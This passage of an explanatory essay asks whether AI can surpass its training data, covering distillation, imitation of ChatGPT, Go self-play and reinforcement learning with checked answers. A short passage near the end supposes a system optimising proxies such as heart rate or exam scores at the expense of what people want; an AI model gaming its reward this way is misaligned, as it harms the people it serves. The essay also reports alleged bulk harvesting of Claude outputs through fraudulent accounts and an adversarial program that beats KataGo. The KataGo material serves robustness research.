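Phi-1 did slightly better than GPT-3.5, which wrote its textbooks and has over a hundred times as many parameters. But this comparison overstates phi-1's relative ability. Much of the gain came from exercises that have the same form as the test, a description of a function followed by its code. The researchers checked that the exercises did not contain the test problems, but practice in the right format still helps. Phi-1 also learned from human programmers' code, selected using GPT-4's judgement, so GPT-3.5 was not its only teacher.

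The quality of the textbooks depended heavily on the people who commissioned them. A language model given a simple request for exercises writes nearly the same ones repeatedly, so the researchers varied the topics, intended readers and function names. For the next model, phi-1.5, they kept the architecture and chose 20,000 topics as starting points for about 20 billion tokens of new text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) concludes that creating such a dataset takes repeated trials and an understanding of what the model doesn't yet know, as well as computing power. The researchers therefore did part of the teaching by designing the course, even though a model wrote the text.

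Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a later model in the series that surpassed its teacher by a wider margin. The model has 14 billion parameters and substantially outperformed GPT-4, its main teacher, at answering questions in science and mathematics. They hardly changed the architecture, and they credit better data, a better order of training and new methods in the later stages. Because they changed all three together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

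### Students that copied the style

Copying everything a strong model can do is much harder than copying one skill. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

At first the copies looked excellent. In blind comparisons with ChatGPT, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good or better. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the best-trained copy also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original open model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

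The results were different for factual knowledge. The researchers tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of questions of the kind that can be answered from Wikipedia.

| Further training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

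ChatGPT scored 31. Training on conversations of every kind made the models worse, while training on a small, targeted set of 6,000 short answers closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. Those answers are very unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test. They probably brought out facts the model had learned in pretraining by showing it what sort of answer to give, much as a weak teacher's labels do.

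Gudibande and colleagues argue that pretraining is the main source of a model's knowledge, and that a modest amount of further training mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Starting from a larger model raised scores far more than training on more conversations did. Imitating a teacher with more knowledge may do harm, because a student trained to give answers beyond its own knowledge learns to guess confidently.

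Phi-1 is only an apparent exception to this. Its machine-written textbooks were part of pretraining, where they made up about a seventh of a collection that was repeated roughly eight times, and it had to learn only one skill. The copies of ChatGPT had at most a thousandth as much imitation data as pretraining data, spread over every subject people ask about. Gudibande and colleagues did not test whether a strong model could teach better by grading the student's own attempts.

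### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, varied the quality of the teacher systematically. They used distillation in the original sense, with the teacher's full probabilities, and trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula for the result has the form

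student's loss = teacher's loss + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N and D are the student's numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the last bracket works as in the Chinchilla formula, with different constants. M measures how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate. It depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's loss. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

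A better teacher has a lower loss, but its student falls further short of it and can end up worse than a weaker teacher's student. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. For example, if a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student falls short by 0.2, the student ends at 2.6. If a better teacher reaches 2.1 but its student falls short by 0.6, the student ends at 2.7. Busbridge and colleagues found that the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew whenever the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit. They attribute this to a difference between the two models' ability to learn, and size is only one part of that ability.

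Some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers, as in the experiments with weak labels. But a student with unlimited capacity and data would end exactly at its teacher's loss, because it is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary training on the text itself has no such limit, so in the experiments it always caught up with distillation, given enough text and compute. Distillation was better only for smaller budgets, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Training a teacher just to produce one student took more compute than training the student directly to the same loss.

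Developers who train on a teacher's text report something similar. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often teaches best. This is an observation from practice, and its cause may differ from the one in Busbridge and colleagues' formula. Either way, a more capable teacher can be harder for a student to learn from.

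### Why open models are only months behind

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that data is the main driver of progress, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only slightly behind the best closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their closed models secret and sell access through an interface. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers through the interface and train on them, but can't see the settings, training tricks and small changes to the architecture. Patel reasons that if these were responsible for most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

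Open models lag closed ones by only a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

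Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, the figure that Patel uses. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Open developers can gather data that resembles a public test, so some of their progress may be narrower than it looks. The closed companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not yet released.

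Some developers clearly copy stronger models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of a pretraining collection of ten trillion. But 16 million exchanges is a lot for the stage in which a pretrained model first learns to reason in steps. Lambert says developers have used around a million prompts for that stage.

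Beren Millidge agrees with Patel that data drives most progress but rejects this explanation of the lag. Millidge's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts, graded by an automatic checker. That stage requires varied tasks and graders that the model can't trick, which developers have to build and can't get by copying answers. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 that learned to reason without any copied examples, though less efficiently. Millidge regards copying mainly as a way to save money. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but a model's answers are far cheaper.

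Release dates also limit what copying can explain. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it equalled. To copy that model, Moonshot would have had to collect its answers, train on them and prepare the release in that time. Lambert makes the same point about the earlier Kimi K3, which probably came out too soon to have learned anything from Claude Fable 5. If these models had closed teachers, the teachers were probably older and weaker, and the students surpassed them.

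Patel's other premise, that competitors cannot copy training methods, is only partly true, because research papers reveal many of the methods that an interface hides. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, which have abundant compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Developers with less compute can then replicate such advances. If every developer uses much the same methods, differences in method cannot create a large gap, however much the shared methods contribute. One would therefore also expect a short lag if algorithms mattered a great deal and spread quickly.

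Growing efficiency also makes it easier to catch up. Ho's rough guess for Epoch AI is that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which is a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, over four months. At that rate, a developer with the leader's current methods and data could match the leader's model of four months ago with less than half the compute that model took. Since the guess covers both data and algorithms, we can't use it to tell which of them followers rely on. Compute alone doesn't explain who is ahead, because Amazon, one of the world's largest providers of computing power, has a longer lag than Moonshot.

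So the lag is weak evidence that data matters more than algorithms, and Patel and Han's measurements are much better evidence. If the closed companies managed to block copying, that would be a more direct test. The lag should then grow considerably if Patel is right about how followers catch up, but Millidge expects it would not.

### What the student already knows

A study of poor teaching shows how much the result depends on the student's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models from several families on too few problems, with unreliable grades, or with rewards based on their own outputs rather than correct answers. Some models kept improving for a long time on the training problems and new ones. Others soon got nearly full marks in training by memorizing and learned little that helped them with other problems.

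Before this training began, the researchers could predict which outcome would occur by checking whether the steps the model wrote down really supported its final answer. The variety of its answers did not predict this. Models could learn from weak teaching only if they had first trained on worked solutions, so better teaching earlier made up for worse teaching later. Extra pretraining on the subject strengthened the effect.

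The teacher's quality limits the student when the student needs knowledge it lacks and can't get elsewhere. Facts are the clearest case, as the copies of ChatGPT showed, and a deaf child's vocabulary is another. The teacher's quality also limits the student when the teacher makes consistent mistakes and the student trains on them long enough to learn them. When the student already has the knowledge, even a poor teacher can show it which task to do, and improving the teacher helps less than preparing the student better. But all these language models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their success with weak teachers doesn't show how far a learner could get without that writing.

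## Go programs trained with and without human games

Board games let researchers test how far a learner can get without human examples, because a program given the rules can produce its own games. Arthur Samuel of IBM tried this with checkers in the 1950s. His 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score combined the advantage in pieces with 16 other features, such as mobility. Samuel had written a list of 38 features, but the program had to learn which to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each was good or bad.

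To learn this, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game and Beta did not. If Alpha proved better, Beta copied its weights. Nobody told the program how good a position was, so Samuel had it compare its score for the position on the board with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Both scores used the same weights, but the second was more reliable because looking ahead accounted for upcoming captures. Alpha changed its weights to bring the first score closer to the second.

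Samuel states that a program can learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. In the paper's tests, however, the program was only approaching the level of "a better-than-average player" after 28 games, and it still could not win a basic ending with two kings against one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) reported that checkers programs could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He took this as a refutation of the belief, close to Lovelace's view, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

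In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that his program still couldn't outplay checkers masters. The list of features may have held the program back. Samuel admitted that he couldn't define some of the concepts experts seemed to use, and the program couldn't invent features of its own.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

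In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. They capture stones by surrounding them, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human experts' games and then improved by playing against itself, so its success did not show whether it needed the human games.

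In 2017 DeepMind removed human games from the training of its Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only by *self-play*, generating its training data by playing against itself. Its builders gave it the rules, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

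The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for every possible move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose or win.

Before each move, the program runs a *tree search* of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates v there, and the program adds this estimate to the running average for every move on the way. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

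Q + c × p × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average estimate for the move so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, the total is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, the network gave move A 60% and move B 10%, and the search has tried A 90 times and B 10 times, for a total of 100 visits. The second term is then 0.066 for A and 0.091 for B, so the search will try B next unless A's average is at least 0.025 higher. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network rates highly but switches to others when those turn out badly.

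After the 1,600 simulations, each move has received some share π of the visits. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks a move at random in proportion to these shares, which gives it varied games to learn from. After that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then changes the weights to reduce

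loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second trains it to match the search, and has the same form as the loss in distillation, with the search as the teacher.

The program can improve by training on its own games because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A loses a large group of stones five moves later and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. Training then pushes the network towards 75% for B, which is B's share of the simulations. In similar positions, the search then begins with B and can use its simulations to look further ahead. The new knowledge comes from applying the rules to work out where moves lead. Turing's reply to Lovelace applies here, since a program can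 have the rules of Go without having worked out all their consequences.

Search added 2,130 points to the rating of AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. By the usual formula, a player 2,130 points behind wins about one game in 200,000.

### What the human games were worth

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the original match, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. During training, it rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to play some variations that professionals did not know more often than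 the standard ones. But it was late to learn ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners learn early.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a new network and a new search. Silver and colleagues therefore trained another network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so predicting human moves better evidently did not make a network better at Go.

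The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games better, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. These figures come from the paper's table, although its main text states the opposite.

Even this comparison changed more than the source of the games. For each position, the human-trained network learned only which move someone had played, while the self-play network learned how the search divided its visits among all the moves. The program AlphaGo Master helps separate these effects because it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features, but then learned by AlphaGo Zero's self-play method.

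| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, as a starting point | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network trained for 40 days | No | 5,185 |

The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master had already gained 1,119 of those points. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came while training still included human games. After 29 million games of self-play, the larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features, which could account for some of the difference. Human games clearly limited the network that only imitated them, but there is much less evidence that they limited a program that began with them and then learned from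 its own play.

Another experiment in the same paper tests Betker's claim almost directly. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older layers with residual ones, which have shortcuts that let information skip a layer, raised the rating by over 600 points. Predicting both the moves and the winner with one network instead of two added about 600 more. A player 1,200 points behind wins about one game in a thousand, so the same games produced players of very different strength. Part of the gain came from faster computation, since every program had five seconds per move, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

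DeepMind then used one algorithm, AlphaZero, to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting each from random play. It reached superhuman strength in all three, so the method's success did not depend on anything specific to Go.

### The same strength with a fiftieth of the computation

AlphaZero's main run for Go used 5,000 of Google's chips for several days. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics processors for a total of about 74 processor-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 1.4 processor-years. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Neither program learned from human games, so the roughly fiftyfold reduction in computing came from the algorithm and its implementation.

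To see which changes mattered, Wu removed one at a time in training runs of about two days and measured how much longer the full program would have taken to train without it.

| Change in KataGo | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Deep search on a quarter of the moves and quick search on the rest | 1.37× |
| Extra trials of unlikely moves, left out of the training targets unless the move proves good | 1.25× |
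| Network layers that summarize the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30× |
| Predicting the final score and who will hold each point | 1.65× |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55× |

The largest gain came from giving the network more detailed feedback. A game's result is a single win or loss, which doesn't show where the loser went wrong. KataGo also learns to predict who will hold each of the board's 361 points at the end, so if it lost because it misjudged one corner, its prediction errors are concentrated there. The first change in the table addresses a different problem, which is that a network needs many finished games to learn who wins but deep searches to learn good moves. KataGo gets more games from the same computation by searching quickly most of the time, and it trains only on the positions it has searched deeply.

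The six factors multiply to about 9. The first four, which could apply to other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that use knowledge of Go account for 2.6. The rest of the fiftyfold saving is harder to explain. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, several of which were still growing, and that differences in implementation also contributed. The best choices may also vary between games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is modeled most closely on KataGo but notes that chess may need a different balance between finishing more games and searching more positions.

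KataGo learned with less computation, but this doesn't show that it could reach a higher level of play than AlphaZero. KataGo's efficiency does make it harder to attribute a program's performance to its data rather than its algorithm, because in self-play the algorithm generates the data. KataGo's search schedule, for example, produces more useful training examples from the same computation.

### Simple strategies that beat superhuman programs

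A program that only plays itself can also fail to learn things that its games never require. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to find such gaps in KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

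The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

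One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Players have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

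Positions in which a ring of stones is under attack are probably rare in self-play. If neither side recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will attack one, and the mistake will seldom be punished. The first repair supports this explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacking program soon lost nearly every game. But after more training, it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo, using a slightly different version of the trick.

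Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each. In the results below, the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at or above the level of top human players.

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Continued practice from attack positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
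| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker, trained separately against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. No repair stopped every new attacker, though, and most of the successful attacks again involved a ring of stones. Given the transformer result, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since playing an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore. They suggest training against a more varied group of opponents, or finding ways to generate many attacks with less computation.

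Missing data explains only part of this weakness. The repaired programs had seen many examples of the trick and could defend against the versions they had practised, but not against variants that look much the same to a person. A human player can explain the defence to a novice in a few words. The programs' failure to generalize from so many examples is a limit of the algorithm, and extra games have so far only partly made up for it.

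### Whether the lesson extends beyond games

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero to argue that human data does not set the limit for AI. In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that the original AlphaGo was only suggestive evidence, because it might have beaten Lee Sedol by applying human ideas more consistently than people do. AlphaGo Zero removed that possibility by surpassing the best players without training on any human games. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they conclude that the limits are things like a system's architecture and how much computation it can use.

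The results support this conclusion for Go. Changes in network design added over a thousand rating points on identical data, and KataGo's better algorithm cut the computation needed by a factor of fifty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that science and engineering are much harder to learn from scratch, but they see no theoretical reason why a system able to learn them should stop at the human level. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle where the system would get its practice.

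David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people cannot produce discoveries that people have not made, and that a learner will soon outgrow any fixed method of writing synthetic data. In their view, the learner needs a source of data that improves along with it, like the opponent in self-play. They therefore expect future systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years, which they call *experience*.

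The rewards in this proposal come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it will reject good ideas they don't appreciate, which limits what the system can learn. Someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Similarly, a system that helps people get fit could learn from their heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches Spanish could learn from exam results. Silver and Sutton add that a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system would have to do the same.

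Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because it has exact rules and an unambiguous winner. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite, and noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in games "did not leap the gap" to open-ended real-world problems.

Because Go has exact rules, AlphaGo Zero could try 1,600 continuations before each move and finish 19 games a second. A system that gives health advice may have to wait months for one result, and it can't replay the same patient's life with different advice. Silver and Sutton propose that the system learn a model of the world and use it to plan. But planning also depends on how accurately the system evaluates the situations it simulates. KataGo had a perfect simulator of Go and still lost after examining ten million positions per move, because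 its network misjudged rings of stones. A system using a learned model of a patient would also make errors in predicting what happens next.

It matters just as much that the winner of a Go game is certain. Heart rate and exam results only partly measure what people want, so a system that optimizes them may neglect the rest. In 1960, Wiener warned that a machine that learns strategy from war games may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival, if the rules for victory don't match what the country wants. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct the reward as they go by reporting how satisfied they are. This would bring back human judgement, though a little of it might guide a great deal of learning.

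Data may still be the main limit where results are slow or hard to measure, even for a system that needs no human examples. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program's tests.

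## Language models that learn from checked answers, and their new proofs

A pretrained language model can be trained on any problem whose answer a program can check. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model generates attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to generate attempts like the successful ones. The program may compare the final number with a known answer in mathematics, or run the code on a set of tests in programming. Because the program acts as a teacher that only grades attempts, nobody has to be able to write out a solution.

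DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took a model straight from pretraining and trained it on problems with a checker but no worked solutions. The model's first-try success rate on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its steps and try other approaches.

### From many attempts to one update

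DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

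Finally, it changes the weights to make every token in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The size of the change is proportional to the advantage.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87 and that of the others is −0.26. Rare successes therefore have a large effect, as do rare failures, since with 15 right attempts the single wrong one gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

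Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, but the comparison within the group makes that network unnecessary. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a wrong step that the model later corrected as much as the correction itself. The mark for an attempt of thousands of tokens also carries only 0.08 bits of information on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

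### Whether this is a way of producing data

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes this training as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use compute and a checker to find good solutions, then train the model to predict them much as it predicts web text. The mathematics supports much of this view, since the update for a successful attempt has the same form as a pretraining step on that text, multiplied by the advantage. Developers can also improve a model by keeping only the correct attempts and training on them as an ordinary dataset.

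But the description leaves out the failures, which are most of the group on a hard problem. The model learns from them which of its own habits to drop, and it can't learn that from a collection of good text. Unlike a web page, which stays useful to later models, an attempt is useful mainly to the model that wrote it, because its advantage depends on what else that model would have written. After a few updates to the model, the training program therefore needs new attempts.

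The model therefore generates its dataset during training, and the quality of that data depends on the problems, the checker, the update rule and the compute available. As in self-play, crediting the result to data also means crediting the algorithm that produced the data.

### Why the model needs an occasional success

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the method depends on what the model can already do. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is 0.05%, and the model would need about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. With groups of 16, about one group in 62,500 would include a success.

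Easier problems, like expert demonstrations, can give a model some initial chance of solving harder ones. This weakens Patel's inference that developers also need enormous numbers of demonstrations in every field. Suppose a problem requires three ideas, and the model has a 1% chance of thinking of each. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on simpler problems that need only one of these ideas raises each chance to 50%, the model will solve the full problem about one time in eight. How far a model can get from a given start therefore depends partly on whether anyone can supply problems of intermediate difficulty.

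### Whether practice adds ability or only brings it out

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one:

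pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a collection of a things. With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

One model can be much better than another on the first try but worse when both get many tries. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model, which has had only pretraining, has a 10% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance on the other two. The model with further training has a 90% chance on each of six problems and no chance on the other four.

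| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained on checked answers, using problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained versions did better on the first try, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its good solutions in fewer attempts but narrows the range of problems it can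 solve. Distillation from a stronger model did widen that range.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since random code hardly ever passes a set of tests.

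*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model.

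A later experiment helps reconcile the two results. Charlie Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) used invented reasoning problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* so that they could control exactly what a model was pretrained on. Training on checked answers extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if the problems were slightly harder than those it could already solve reliably. Training on problems it had already mastered did not extend what it could solve, and neither did training on much harder problems, because it had no successes to learn from.

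Part of the dispute is about how to measure ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof. "Already able" therefore has to mean able within some number of attempts, and researchers choose that number. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, although it is unlikely to do so on several such problems in a row. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model has gained an ability by any practical standard, even if the base model could in principle have found the solution.

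The right number of attempts to measure also depends on how people will use the model. A user who cannot check an answer needs the first attempt to be right, while a user with a reliable checker can run the model thousands of times and keep the one success. Pass@k measures the performance that the second user gets, and that user would be worse off if training narrowed the model's range.

### Compiler errors in an unfamiliar language

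A checker can raise a model's success even when the model's weights don't change. *The AI That Taught Itself* (Gruet, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Southern California by Minda Li, an undergraduate, and Li's adviser Bhaskar Krishnamachari. They chose Idris because they wanted a programming language so obscure that they had never heard of it. About 2,000 public collections of Idris code exist online, compared with over 24 million for Python.

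Li gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, 56 Idris exercises from a practice website. It solved 22 of them, or 39%, compared with 90% for exercises in Python and 74% in Erlang. Documentation and reference guides raised the Idris figure to the low sixties. Li then gave the model the error messages from the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the computer, and let it try again up to 20 times per exercise. With this feedback, it solved 96%.

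Neither researcher could write Idris or tell whether the code was correct. The compiler checked the code, so their ignorance of the language did not limit the result. Krishnamachari takes the experiment as evidence against the idea that a model is only as good as the data it has seen.

That is a fair reading if data means the training data. But the error messages gave GPT-5 new, specific information about Idris, and the model had probably learned much of what it needed from similar languages, such as Haskell. The extra attempts may also have mattered more than the messages. If the model had about a 13% chance of solving each failed exercise on any fresh attempt, 20 attempts without messages would explain the entire gain. Testing it that way would show how much the feedback added. The model kept nothing from one exercise to the next, and Li now wants to make it improve as it works through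 them.

### A conjecture about quantum computers

Success on unsolved problems can show that a model has gone beyond its sources, unlike success on exercises, whose answers are already known. In 2025, a group including the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that combines a language model with automatic scoring, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and equalled it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area could have obtained any one of these results within months.

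In November 2026, a startup announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns a quantum computer that answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits. Earlier researchers had proved that if the computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.

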